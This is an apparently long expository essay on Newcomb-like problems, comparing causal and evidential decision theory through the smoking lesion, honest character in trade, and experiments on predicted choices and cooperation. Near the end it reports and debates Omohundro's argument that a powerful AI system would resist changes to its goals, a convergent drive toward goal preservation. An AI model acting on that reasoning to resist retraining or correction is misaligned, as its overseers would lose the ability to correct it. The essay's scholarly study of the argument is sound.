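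| | Arrives confident | Arrives shy |
|---|---|---|
| Acts boldly | $100,000 (gets the job) | −$10 (the interviewer laughs at him) |
| Acts timidly | $100,000 (gets the job) | $0 |

Timidity is never worse here and is sometimes better, so a candidate who reasons causally during the interview will be timid. But he knows beforehand that he will reason this way, so he arrives looking shy and gets nothing. A candidate who has already decided to be bold arrives looking confident and gets the job. Boldness can have the higher evidential value even if the link between looks and conduct is weak. If they match with probability *p*, it does when 100,000*p* − 10(1 − *p*) > 100,000(1 − *p*), or *p* > 0.500025.

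The example works only if resolving to be bold makes a person look confident. If shyness is a matter of temperament, a shy man who resolves to be bold will still look shy and lose his $10.

Soares concedes that people mostly do well in these situations. In many of them, what others know about you makes little difference to what you get. In others, you don't notice that you are making a decision. For example, few managers wonder which pitch they would have heard if they had been a different sort of manager. When people do notice a decision, they usually also care about being nice, fair or honourable, which changes what they stand to gain. Soares accepts that these feelings may have developed for repeated dealings in small groups, but thinks they often work between strangers too.

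Soares knows at least two unreliable people who can't hold down a job and blame bad luck. Each time they let somebody down, they believe they are taking the best option available, and neither can hide their unreliability. This is anecdotal, and employers may simply have noticed their past behaviour. But if Soares is right about them, they are losing money because they face a Newcomb-like problem and don't recognise it.

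### When a correlation is not a prediction

If a correlation between your choice and something you can't influence were enough to make a problem Newcomb-like, some Newcomb-like problems would have no predictor. The best known is the smoking lesion. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Suppose you believe them and are sure that smoking itself is harmless. In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, smoking is worth 1 to you and cancer is worth −10, and you put the probability of cancer at 0.8 if you smoke and 0.2 if you don't. The evidential value of smoking is 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and that of not smoking is 0.2 × (−10) = −2. By the evidential rule, you should therefore give up a harmless pleasure to avoid evidence that you have the gene, which almost everyone thinks is wrong.

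The philosopher Ellery Eells offered a reply in 1982, now known as the tickle defense. If the gene works by making you want to smoke, you can notice the desire before you choose. If you notice it, your probability of cancer is 0.8 whether you smoke or not, so smoking is worth −7 and abstaining −8. If you notice no desire, the probability is 0.2 either way, and the values are −1 and −2. In both cases, the evidential rule agrees with the causal rule that you should smoke.

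This defense needs two assumptions, which *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* examines in a commentary on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. One is that the gene acts through a desire. Bas van Fraassen suggested a gene that also affects whether a person who intends to smoke does so. Ahmed answers that such a person is choosing whether to *try* to smoke, and that trying gives her no evidence about the gene. The commentary accepts this answer.

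It treats the other assumption, that people know what they want, as more doubtful. Decision theory requires an agent to act in line with her desires but doesn't require her to know them, and many psychological theories hold that we often act on hidden desires. A woman who doesn't know why she reaches for a cigarette may learn something about herself by noticing that she did.

Soares's definition requires that if you had been going to act differently, you would have given off different signals. Newcomb's predictor meets this condition, because it would have put the million in the other box if you had been the kind of person who leaves the transparent one. The gene doesn't, because changing how you reason about smoking would not have changed your genes. Suppose a lender turns you down because many people on your street have failed to repay. Your address may be correlated with whether you would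 repay, but becoming more reliable would not change your address. If she turns you down after an hour's conversation, becoming more reliable might have changed her mind.

Philosophers who think real Newcomb problems are common often define them more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says realistic versions are plentiful, and that their essential feature is an inferior act that is correlated with a good state but does not help cause it. Gallow mentions a voter who takes the fact that she is going to the polls as evidence that people like her are going too, though her own vote will almost certainly make no difference. He also mentions Calvinists, who believe that God settled long ago who is going to heaven. For a Calvinist, resisting a temptation is evidence of being chosen but can't affect whether one is.

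In *Prisoner's Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, reproduced in part in *Prisoners Dilemma*, David Lewis makes a similar claim about two prisoners who must each decide whether to inform on the other. In his version, each can take $1,000, and each receives $1 million if the other doesn't take his $1,000. If your partner thinks very much as you do, his choice takes the place of the prediction. In the more familiar version, the payoffs are prison terms. Suppose you each serve five years if you both inform and one year if neither does, and that if only one informs, he goes free and the other serves eight. If you are 80% confident that your partner will do as you do, you can expect to serve 4 years if you inform and 2.4 if you don't, but under the causal rule you should still inform.

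How often people face Newcomb-like problems depends on how similar the reasoning behind their decisions is. Voters may be a poor example. Bermúdez, a contributor to the collection Gallow reviews, discusses students before a 1992 referendum in Canada. Those planning to vote Yes expected a larger Yes vote than those planning to vote No. Ahmed takes this as evidence that voters treat their own vote as a sign of how others will vote, but Bermúdez points out that the students might have chosen the side they already expected to win.

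Central banks are a more convincing example, because the public really does try to predict what they will do. Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, calls the theory of rational expectations a perfect practical case. On this theory, the public forecasts policy as well as the available information allows. In the standard story, firms and workers set prices and wages according to what they expect the bank to do. If they expect restraint, the bank can create jobs by expanding the money supply. If they expect expansion, holding back would cause a recession. Either way, the bank does better at that moment by expanding. But if the public can see that the bank reasons like this, the country gets inflation and no extra jobs.

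### How an honest character can pay

Long before Soares's essay, philosophers and economists were asking whether people benefit from having a character that others can see. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier compares straightforward maximizers, who break an agreement whenever they would gain by it, with constrained maximizers, who keep agreements with people they expect to keep theirs. If everyone could see everyone else's character perfectly, constrained maximizers would clearly do better, since nobody would make agreements with straightforward maximizers. They would lose this advantage if nobody could see anyone's character. Gauthier held that people are *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not with certainty.

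A small example shows how well others have to judge. Two people can trade, which pays each of them 4. If one of them cheats, she gets 6. Without a trade, each gets 1. Suppose that your possible partners are all honest, that they judge your character correctly with probability *r*, and that they trade only with people they judge to be honest. An honest person trades when they judge her correctly, and otherwise gets 1:

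4*r* + 1(1 − *r*) = 1 + 3*r*

A cheat trades only when they misjudge her:

6(1 − *r*) + 1*r* = 6 − 5*r*

Honesty pays better when 1 + 3*r* > 6 − 5*r*, which means *r* > 0.625.

| Partners judge correctly | Honest person gets | Cheat gets |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 2.50 | 3.50 |
| 62.5% | 2.875 | 2.875 |
| 75% | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 3.70 | 1.50 |

If some partners are cheats, an honest trader also loses whenever she misjudges one of them, so *r* has to be higher. A trader who can fake an honest face perfectly gets 6 every time, which is more than an honest trader can get. The argument therefore works only if faking is difficult and judging is fairly accurate.

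Even at *r* = 0.9, an honest trader who has found a partner would get 2 more by cheating this once. Greene compares decision theory to an experiment and asks what the experimenter should vary. If you vary the act and keep the partner's judgement fixed, cheating is better by 2. If you vary the way the person makes decisions, the partner's judgement varies too, and honesty is better when *r* is above 0.625. Gauthier thought that if a disposition is the best one to have, acting on it is rational too. Many causal decision theorists disagree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can accept that you should cultivate a disposition to take one box, while insisting that it is irrational to leave the thousand when the boxes are in front of you.

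The accepted half doesn't help Parfit's traveller, who can't acquire a disposition by deciding to. The economist Robert Frank, in *Passions Within Reason* (1988), suggests that emotions give people such dispositions without their having to think about it. In one of his examples, a thief considers stealing a man's briefcase, which is worth less than the pay the man would lose by going to court. If the man is known to be coolly self-interested, the thief can take it safely. If he is known to be someone who would get furious and go to court regardless, the thief leaves it alone. His anger would cost him money if the theft happened, but it makes the theft unlikely. Guilt and love can work the same way if others can detect them and they are hard to fake. Blushing, for example, is hard to produce or suppress on purpose.

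Frank expected a mixture of honest people and cheats, because checking people's characters takes time and effort. Where nearly everyone is honest, partners stop checking, *r* falls, and cheats begin to do well. As cheats multiply, checking becomes worthwhile again. This mixture would also explain why some people lack the feelings that help others.

In *Translucent Players*, Capraro and Halpern (2016) use a related idea in a game-theoretic model. Their players believe that the other side may notice if they switch strategies, for instance because a partner in a prisoner's dilemma senses the guilt of someone about to defect. With this assumption, the model reproduces many regularities in how people play well-known laboratory games.

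An honest trader also gives up 2 in every trade, and at *r* = 0.75 a quarter of her possible partners wrongly turn her away.

### Is it only reputation?

A sceptic can explain all this without prediction. Suppose that after each trade there is a probability *d* of another, and that anyone who cheats once never trades again. Compared with honesty, cheating gains 2 now and loses 3 in every later round. Honesty is better when 4/(1 − *d*) > 6 + *d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* > 0.4. So if another trade is at least as likely as not, an ordinary causal reasoner will keep her word even if nobody can read her face.

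The post discussed in the LessWrong thread *Realworld Newcomblike Problems* lists everyday candidates such as cheating in exams and shoplifting, on the idea that people would not have useful exams or cheap shops if they were willing to cheat and steal. Critics reply that students do cheat, and exams survive because invigilators catch some of them. Similarly, a judge can't undo a murder by sentencing the murderer, but the sentence may deter others, so he can justify it without appealing to any effect on the past. The defender of the list answers that deterrence can't be the whole explanation, because punishments that nobody has ever used can still deter. That reply seems weak, since a threat can frighten people before anyone carries it out.

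The critics are probably right about most items on the list, but their explanation doesn't cover the traveller. If the driver has never heard of him and will never see him again, neither of them can be protecting a reputation. Repeated dealings may well explain why people feel shame about breaking promises, but on that night the driver has only the man's face and voice to go on. One commenter on the list gave another example, a one-round prisoner's dilemma against an excellent judge of character who cooperates only with those he expects to cooperate. The player does better by being trustworthy, even though she has no later rounds in which to earn back what she gives up by cooperating.

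### Do real cases exist?

Briggs argues in *Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* that the decision rules rarely disagree, and that when they do, people can often change some other part of the problem's description without deciding which rule is right. Conscience can be treated this way. Suppose an honest trader would feel guilt that she values at −3. Once her guilt is counted, cheating is worth 3 to her and trading fairly is worth 4, so she should trade fairly by either rule and does not face a Newcomb problem.

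This redescription is more respectable than inventing a utility function to fit whatever someone does, because she really feels the guilt and can report it. But it only moves the problem elsewhere. Someone without a conscience would do worse with the same partners, and her upbringing, or perhaps natural selection, gave her feelings that suit a world where people read faces. So the honest trader handles the problem through guilt.

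Bermúdez goes further than Briggs and denies that any real case is a Newcomb problem. He counts a choice as one only if the evidential and causal rules conflict and the person choosing can see that they do. To see the conflict, she must know her own probabilities and desires. But then, he argues, the tickle defense applies. She already knows the facts about herself that the predictor used, so her act tells her nothing new about the prediction. P(*s* given *a*) therefore equals P(*s*), and the two rules agree.

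This result is about ideal agents, as Spencer makes clear in *Newcomb's Problem*, and it relies on self-knowledge that people tend to lack. The other contributors to the collection argue or assume that Newcomb problems are possible. If Bermúdez is right, the ideal reasoner escapes Newcomb problems, but a person who can't see her own motives may still learn something from her choice. That is awkward for anyone who thinks that only idealized agents face these problems.

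The argument also has a gap, because knowing your inclinations is different from knowing how your deliberation will end. *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* makes this point against a similar argument of Ahmed's: until you have made up your mind, your choice still gives you new information, and once you are certain of it, the evidential value of the alternative is undefined, as it is in the choice between the five and the ten. Gallow adds that Bermúdez denies that these choices are Newcomb problems, not that people face them. That classification doesn't affect whether the traveller spends the night in the desert.

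The blog post *Against Newcomb* (2025) concludes that it is irrational to believe you are in a Newcomb problem. It argues that to know your act will match the prediction, you must either know both of them or know of some mechanism that connects them. If the mechanism bypasses your deliberation, you have no real choice, and if it leaves your deliberation free, you can't know about the match until you have deliberated. This last claim seems wrong. You can learn from a predictor's record that she usually gets people right, including people who thought hard about their choice, just as you can know that a weather forecaster is reliable without knowing tomorrow's weather.

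*Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* describes a way to give someone that belief without a brain scanner. An experimenter tells you that the pill you have just swallowed stops you forming memories for a few minutes, and that you also took one yesterday before making this same choice. A transparent box holds $10. An opaque box holds $1,000 if you took only that box yesterday, and nothing if you took both. You have often watched him predict other people correctly. If you believe him, you are reasoning about a Newcomb problem even if the story is false and the other subjects were paid actors. The commentary's guess is that many people would be more than 80% confident that he was telling the truth. With these amounts, the evidential rule favours taking only the opaque box if the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time.

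### What an everyday case would need

A workplace bonus can have the same structure. Suppose a manager sets each employee's bonus on Monday, based on how hard he expects them to work that week, and announces it on Friday. An employee who slacks off that week does not lower her bonus, but if the manager knows her well, her slacking off is evidence that he chose a small one. Her choice is a Newcomb problem if he never revises the bonus and a bad week will not count against her next year. Real managers rarely meet either condition, which is one reason clean examples are hard to find.

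Borrowing money from a stranger can resemble the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. Suppose a woman has lost her wallet and needs $50 for the last ferry. She has no one to call, and missing the ferry would cost her $300. A stranger who lends only to people he thinks will repay talks to her for ten minutes, lends her the money, and gives her an address to send it to. If he judges her correctly with probability *p*, her expected gain over missing the ferry is $250*p* if she is the kind of person who repays and $300(1 − *p*) if she isn't. Being the repaying kind is better when *p* > 0.545. Once she is on the ferry, however, both causal and evidential decision theory recommend not repaying, if she cares only about money.

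If a stranger lends a woman money and she decides at home whether to repay him, she faces a Newcomb-like problem only if she has nothing further to gain from him or from anyone who might hear of it. Repaying must also leave her worse off by her own standards, because if the thought of keeping the money makes her miserable, she has no conflict to resolve. And the stranger's decision to lend must depend on how she makes decisions. If he lends her the money because she is well dressed, he would also have lent it to a well-dressed person who would not repay him.

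That last condition is difficult to meet in full. Suppose she honestly means to repay, but on the ferry another passenger gives her a clever argument for keeping the money that had never occurred to her. Her face during those ten minutes could not have reflected it. If the argument persuades her, she has caught the ferry and keeps the $50, even though the stranger judged her intentions correctly. Her choice on the ferry is Newcomb-like only to the extent that he could tell whether such an argument would persuade her.

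## What do people choose in Newcomb-like problems, and does it pay?

Few people will ever face a predictor like Newcomb's, but experimenters can tell participants that their choice has been predicted. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky did this in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). Forty participants first answered several dozen questions about prisoner's dilemmas, for points that were converted into money. Shafir and Tversky then told them that a program from MIT had analysed their answers and predicted their choice in one last problem. Box A held 20 points. Box B held 250 points if the program expected them to take only Box B, and nothing if it expected them to take both. Participants were also told that 92% of the people who had taken only Box B so far had found the 250 points, compared with 17% of those who had taken both.

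Most participants (65%) took only Box B. This was the right choice by the evidential rule, because Box B alone had an expected value of 0.92 × 250 = 230 points, compared with 20 + 0.17 × 250 = 62.5 for both boxes. By the causal rule, they gave up 20 points.

There was no such program. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) guesses that the researchers put 250 points in every Box B, in which case everyone who left Box A gave up 20 points. He also doubts that participants thought hard about the choice. They earned about $6 on average for the whole session, and the last problem was worth around a dollar. The session took about 40 minutes, including the earlier questions, so participants had little time or reason to question the claim about the program.

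Another objection, from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, is that participants may have thought the program had detected their first inclination. They could notice that inclination themselves, so by the tickle defense they should take both boxes even under the evidential rule. Neal sees little reason to think they believed this.

### Would a real program have made one-boxers richer?

Shafir and Tversky looked back at the earlier answers and found a simple rule that would have identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal points out that the rule would probably do worse on new people, since the researchers chose it to fit these 40. But with 20 points in one box and 250 in the other, a predictor only has to be right more than 54% of the time for evidential decision theory to favour taking one box. At the reported accuracy, one-boxers would have averaged 175 points and two-boxers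 92.5.

This doesn't mean that a two-boxer would gain by switching. Neal describes how someone could build a working predictor from ordinary facts about people, such as whether they have taken a philosophy course, where they were born and how tall they are. In one example, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% would take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% would. The predictor does best by predicting one box for everyone in the small group and for a random 13.9% of the large one. It then predicts correctly for 77% of one-boxers and 77% of two-boxers.

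One-boxers do much better on average here, because most of them come from the small group. But everyone in the small group finds the money, including those who take both boxes, and nobody can join that group by taking one box. Neal concludes that people in this situation should take both boxes. If they knew which group they were in, they would also take both under the evidential rule, since within a group a person's choice is no evidence about the prediction.

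A program that predicts people's choices from their answers to similar problems is a harder case. If someone had changed her mind about how to reason in prisoner's dilemmas, she would have given different answers, and the program might have predicted a different choice. The program is more like a lender who talks to you for an hour than one who looks up your address.

### Real money and an imaginary AI

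Naito and Shirado (2026) ran a larger test in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, with 1,305 people in four online studies. In the first two, Box A held $1, and Box B held $3 or nothing. The experimenters told participants that an AI system had already predicted their choice and that nothing they did could change what was in Box B. They did not say how accurate the system was. For comparison, they told other participants that a random device had decided whether to fill Box B.

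| | Took only Box B, AI prediction | Took only Box B, random device |
|---|---|---|
| First study (200 people) | 41% | 26% |
| Second study (601 people), no interaction | 45.0% | 15.3% |
| Second study, interaction first | 42.0% | 15.3% |

In the last row, participants in the AI group first exchanged eight messages with a chatbot. It asked about their last expensive purchase and had instructions to end by claiming to know what they would do next. The conversation made no real difference.

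The column for the random device shows that between 15% and 26% of people left a dollar behind when a wheel had filled the boxes. That is a mistake under either rule, and these people had passed a comprehension test. Some one-boxing in these experiments must therefore come from inattention or a taste for gambling. Naito and Shirado found that people who liked taking risks were more likely to take one box. The prediction accounts for the rest of the one-boxing, which is still a lot.

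With these payoffs, the evidential rule favors taking only Box B if the predictor is right more than two times in three. On average, participants in the second study thought that the AI would match their choice 62% or 63% of the time. At 62%, Box B alone is worth 0.62 × $3 = $1.86, and both boxes are worth $1 + 0.38 × $3 = $2.14. One-boxers and two-boxers also gave similar estimates. So the evidential rule, applied to participants' stated beliefs, explains one-boxing only for those whose trust in the AI was well above average. Naito and Shirado suggest that one-boxers were more inclined to act as they expected themselves to, but they did not measure this directly.

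There was no real predictor, so taking one box always earned $1 less than taking both. About 43% of the people who heard about the AI took one box. If Box B was full, the group averaged $3.57 instead of the $4 from taking both boxes, a loss of 10.7%. If it was empty, they averaged 57 cents instead of $1, a loss of 42.9%.

People learned only slowly from experience. In another study, 201 people made the choice five times and learned the result after each round, while the AI made the same prediction every time. When it always predicted two boxes, leaving Box B empty, one-boxing declined, but 30.6% of people still took only Box B in the last round. Chu and Chu's participants seem to have learned faster, since they learned to avoid money pumps within minutes.

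The remaining study used stories without money. In one, a company has already decided whether to offer you a job, based on a prediction of whether you will interview elsewhere. Another company you like equally well now invites you to an interview, and declining can't affect the first company's decision. Across three stories of this type, people chose the equivalent of one box in 10.6% of cases when there was no predictor, 26.7% when the predictor was an AI and 36.6% when it was a human expert.

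The larger effect for human experts may reflect habit. Declining the other interview can be sensible when a manager who is judging your loyalty might hear about it. The only thing in the story that rules this out is a statement that the decision is final, and people who have spent their lives around managers may not fully take that in.

### What do people say they would choose?

Opinion polls avoid the problem of small stakes because the million is imaginary, but respondents lose nothing by answering carelessly. *A survey of polls on Newcomb's problem*, by Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein, collects every poll they could find. It reports that professional philosophers favour two boxes by a substantial but not overwhelming majority, and that decision theorists favour them more strongly. Most other groups favour one box by about the same margin as philosophers favour two.

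Many people have no view on Newcomb's problem. In an earlier round of the PhilPapers survey, a large poll of philosophers and philosophy students, 1,254 of 3,226 respondents (38.9%) said they weren't familiar enough with the problem. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?* reports that 142 of 217 undergraduates chose neither one-boxing nor two-boxing, and that the others split about evenly.

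The size of the prize also affects the answers. *Normative uncertainty in Newcomb's problem* points out that someone can think two-boxing is probably right and still take one box as a hedge. Suppose she gives a 10% chance to the theories that favour one box, and the predictor is nearly perfect. If those theories are right, taking both boxes costs her about $999,000, and if they are wrong, taking one box costs her $1,000. Weighted by her confidence, the expected losses are $99,900 and $900, so she takes one box. If the opaque box held at most $2,000, the expected losses would be $100 and $900, and she would take both.

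Polls about a million dollars are a poor guide to everyday temptations. One-boxing was more common in Shafir and Tversky's experiment, where the prize was 12.5 times the sure amount, than in Naito and Shirado's, where it was three times. But Shafir and Tversky also told people that the predictor was very accurate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prize's relative size.

### Cooperation when the other player's move is unknown

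In Shafir and Tversky's main experiment, participants played prisoner's dilemmas and were sometimes told the other player's choice. Many competed both when told that the other player had competed and when told that the other player had cooperated, but cooperated when told nothing.

The prison terms from the earlier example show why this doesn't fit the causal rule. If your partner has informed on you, informing gets you five years instead of eight. If he has kept quiet, it gets you no time instead of one year. If you don't know which he did, and the probability that he kept quiet is *q*, you serve 5(1 − *q*) years on average by informing and *q* + 8(1 − *q*) by keeping quiet. The difference is 3 − 2*q*, so informing shortens your expected sentence by between one and three years whatever *q* is. Someone who wants the shorter sentence, and would inform if they knew either choice had been made,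 should therefore also inform without knowing. Decision theorists call this the *sure-thing principle*.

Kindness can't explain the pattern either. A person who cooperates out of fairness should be most willing to do so when she knows the other player has cooperated, but these participants competed in that case.

The evidential rule does fit. If you and the other player think alike, your choice is evidence about his move while you don't know it. Once you know his move, your choice gives you no further evidence about it, so you should compete under both the evidential and the causal rule.

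But the same pattern appears where people's choices are not evidence about the outcome. The encyclopedia article *Non-consequential reasoning* describes people who, after playing a gamble once, are willing to play again if they know they won or know they lost, but not if they don't know the result. Their choice to play again is not evidence about whether they won the first time, so the evidential rule gives them no reason to hesitate.

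Tversky and Shafir's explanation is that people facing uncertainty often don't think through what they would do in each case. In *The Disjunction Effect in Choice Under Uncertainty* (1992), they report that people stop violating the sure-thing principle when they become aware of what they would prefer under each outcome. This awareness would not change a convinced evidential reasoner's mind, because she already knows she would compete in each known case. Croson (1999), in *The disjunction effect and reason-based choice in games*, found the effect again when she asked players what they expected the others to do instead of telling them. It appeared in Shafir and Tversky's dilemma, an uneven version of it and a game that wasn't a dilemma.

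So most of this cooperation is probably a confusion, though it sometimes helps. Two prisoners who both fail to think it through end up better off than two who reason causally, but a confused prisoner whose partner reasons causally does worst of all. Shafir and Tversky called such behaviour *quasi-magical thinking*, in which people act as though their choice could influence something it can't, without believing that it does. *Evolving useful delusions* (2014) uses a model to argue that selfish agents can come to cooperate because they have evolved mistaken beliefs about a game, so natural selection might have favoured some confusion of this kind.

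Another possibility is that people bring habits from repeated dealings into games they will play only once. If so, the habits are not very precise. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas against a computer that cooperated until the player competed once, then competed for the rest of the game. The players knew this strategy, so they didn't have to guess the computer's intentions, and they had no reason to be kind to a machine. Only 1–3% played exactly as a rational self-interested player would, and only 3–8% did so at least 95% of the time. People who can't find the best policy against a computer whose strategy they know are unlikely to have worked out when a stranger's cooperation depends on their own.

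### Holding an arm in cold water

Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, constructed something like the smoking lesion in a laboratory. The smoking lesion is an artificial-looking problem in which a gene causes both a desire and a disease. In the experiment, thirty-eight undergraduates held a forearm in very cold water for as long as they could stand it, then exercised and did it again. Before the second attempt, some heard that an increase in their tolerance was a sign of good health, and others heard that a decrease was. People's tolerance tended to shift in the direction that signalled good health.

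Enduring the pain could not improve the students' health, which was already fixed. According to Stanford University News Service, Tversky's view was that they tried to influence the result even though it isn't rational to think that a good test result can make you healthier. Under the causal rule, you should take your arm out when the pain outweighs whatever you gain by keeping it in. Under the evidential rule, it can be worth suffering a little longer for better news if you overlook your own motive.

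Most participants denied that they had tried to change their result, which matters because the tickle defense applies only to students who know their own motives. If a student knows that she held on in order to look healthy, her time in the water is evidence about her motives and almost none about her heart. Students who couldn't see their own motives are real examples of the people Bermúdez's argument about ideal agents leaves out.

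In the later study *Effort denial in self-deception*, women changed their pain tolerance to get good news about the future quality of their skin, but the effort they reported changed in the opposite direction. The proposed explanation is that people divide their belief between two accounts of an action, that they chose it freely or that something outside their control caused it, and favour whichever suits them. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010), in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, used four dot-tracking experiments to test the related idea that people can treat their own acts as evidence in this way only if the situation is vague enough to allow either account.

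Psychologists and philosophers disagree about whether part of a self-deceived person knows the truth. *Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) treats the behaviour as a person sending signals to herself. *Real Self-Deception* (Mele, 1998) objects to the usual comparison of self-deception with one person deceiving another. On a simpler view, a wish to be healthy just biases how people judge their own effort. The students' behaviour would look the same on either account.

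None of the students became healthier by holding on longer. But choosing an act because it is a sign of something good can be useful when the act also causes it. A man who runs partly to prove to himself that he is healthy still gets fitter.

### Can strangers tell who will cooperate?

These experiments involved no real predictor, so they can't show whether it pays to be someone who takes one box. The predictors most of us actually face are other people, and in 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested how well people predict each other's choices. Participants talked in groups of three for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma with each other. After talking, they predicted one another's choices more accurately than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) confirmed the result with three new studies and a reanalysis of the data from all known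 replications. They point out that these participants had a reason to deceive each other, whereas the people being judged in much other research on first impressions had little reason to deceive anyone.

Even if partners judge character better than chance, honesty may not be the better policy. In the trading example above, it was the better policy if honest partners judged everyone's character correctly more than 62.5% of the time. But real judges may not be equally good at recognising honest people and cheats. If they trust an honest person with probability *h* and a cheat with probability *c*, the honest person averages 1 + 3*h* and the cheat 1 + 5*c*, so honesty is the better policy only if 3*h* > 5*c*.

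Suppose three quarters of the people being judged are honest, and the judges trust 80% of the honest people and 60% of the cheats. The judges are right 70% of the time, compared with 62.5% if they trusted the same number of people at random. Yet honest people average 3.4 and cheats average 4. If the judges trusted only 45% of the cheats, cheats would average 3.25, less than honest people. So whether honest people do better depends on how often the judges trust cheats, which may not be clear from the judges' overall accuracy.

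Even accurate predictions in Frank and colleagues' experiment would be ambiguous, because participants talked to the people whose choices they predicted and made their own choices afterwards. If two of them got on well, each might become more willing to cooperate and also expect the other to. The conversation would then have made their predictions accurate, even if neither had read the other's character. This kind of accuracy is less helpful to Parfit's traveller, who needs the driver to predict what he will do once he is home, but it would help someone who becomes trustworthy because another person has been kind to her.

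The players also had no choice of partner. When people can refuse to play, as the driver can refuse to give a lift, honest players gain more from looking honest, but so do cheats. Myagkov and Orbell's *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* starts from the conflict between everyone's reason to persuade others that they will cooperate and their reason to see through the same persuasion from others. An experiment that measured how often honest people and cheats found partners, and what each group earned, would come closer to showing whether an honest character pays.

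## Do people's values drift, and do people defend them?

The stranger who lent a woman $50 for the last ferry had to judge whether she would still want to repay him once she got home. That is fairly safe to predict a few hours ahead. It is much harder for her to predict what she will want in thirty years, and she has more at stake than the lender did, because the person she becomes will decide what happens to her savings, her friendships and any work she leaves unfinished.

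### Why a maximizer would protect its goals

The computer scientist Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that almost any sufficiently powerful AI system would try to keep its goals from changing. He gives the example of an agent that loves books, which would work against its original goal if an arsonist gave it the goal of burning them.

The argument takes one line of mathematics. Let U be the agent's present scale of values and V the scale that would replace it. Let *v* be the act that the agent would choose tomorrow if it had V. An agent that kept U could also choose *v*, if *v* turned out to be best by U. So

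max EU(*a*) ≥ EU(*v*)

where the maximum is over all the acts available tomorrow and both sides measure expected utility by U. When the agent decides whether to switch, U is the only standard it has, and by that standard switching never helps and usually hurts. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) gives the case of a chess robot that resists a change that would make it play checkers too. If it now plays ten games of chess a day and would afterwards play five of each, it loses five games a day by its present scale. The value that its later self would put on checkers doesn't count.

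The same reasoning applies to nearly any goal. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) therefore lists goal preservation among the commonly suggested "convergent" goals, which help an agent achieve a very wide range of other things.

The inequality assumes that an agent's scale of values affects the world only through the acts it chooses. Omohundro mentions three odd cases in which this fails because the scale is itself physically stored. An agent might have a goal about the contents of its own memory. Storing a rarely used part of the scale might take more resources than that part is worth. And other agents might react to what the scale contains, so an agent could deter attackers by adding a taste for revenge, even revenge that harms the agent itself, and letting others see it. Frank's angry briefcase owner and Parfit's traveller in the desert are both examples of the third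 case. If the traveller could rewrite his own values, he would make himself care about keeping promises, for purely selfish reasons.

*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to keep its goals. On its account, this kind of rationality requires only that you take suitable means to the goals you have. Suppose a woman is writing a novel and on Tuesday stops wanting to. She worked on it while she had the goal, and once she has dropped the goal she is not neglecting it, so she never fails to take the means to a goal she has.

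This seems right about a change she can't foresee. It is less convincing if she knows on Monday that going to a party on Tuesday will make her stop wanting to write. She could easily stay at home, and if she goes, she neglects a means to a goal she still has. Omohundro needs only the weaker claim that an agent will guard against changes it can foresee.

The weaker claim doesn't require an agent to calculate expected utilities. The agent has to care about something in the future, foresee that its later self will affect it, and have a way to interfere that is less bad than the loss. Heuristic agents could fail to meet any of these conditions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) emphasises the first condition. It objects that stories about AI systems that defend a goal no matter what assume one overriding goal, whereas evolved agents such as humans have no single utility function. They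 have a great many separate mechanisms, such as hunger and pain, each a rough proxy for evolutionary fitness. An agent like this has no master goal to protect. A man who loses his taste for jazz probably won't mourn it, because he still has all his other tastes.

So the dissolution argument predicts that people will let their values change with little resistance. The opposing view predicts that they will resist a change if they see it coming and it threatens something they care about.

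### How much do people's values change?

Psychologists have mostly measured value change with questionnaires developed by Shalom Schwartz. Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks it is important to be rich, and rate how much each person resembles them. The answers give scores on ten values, which Schwartz arranges in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as security and conformity, are compatible, while opposite values, such as power and concern for everyone's welfare, conflict.

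A group's average score can stay the same while individuals change a great deal. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo score 5, 4 and 3 on achievement. If Ann and Cleo later swap scores, the average is the same, although two of the three people have changed. If everyone instead drops by one point, the average falls, but Ann still cares most about achievement and Cleo least. Researchers therefore also report *rank-order stability*, the correlation between people's scores at two times. It is 1 when everyone keeps their position relative to the others, and 0 when the early scores don't help predict the later ones.

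Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues (2016), in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, four years apart. Rank-order stability averaged 0.69 over the first four years and 0.77 over the next four. If scores follow a bell curve, 0.69 means about 74% of the people in the top half at the first survey are still there at the second, compared with 50% by chance. On average, participants came to care more about power, conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and self-transcendence (the welfare of other people and of nature), and less about achievement. Their average openness to change stayed the same.

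Vecchione and colleagues also compared each person's ranking of the ten values with their ranking four years later. For three quarters of the participants, the correlation was above 0.45 over the first interval and above 0.61 over the second. The other quarter reordered their values considerably, at an age when many people choose a career or a spouse.

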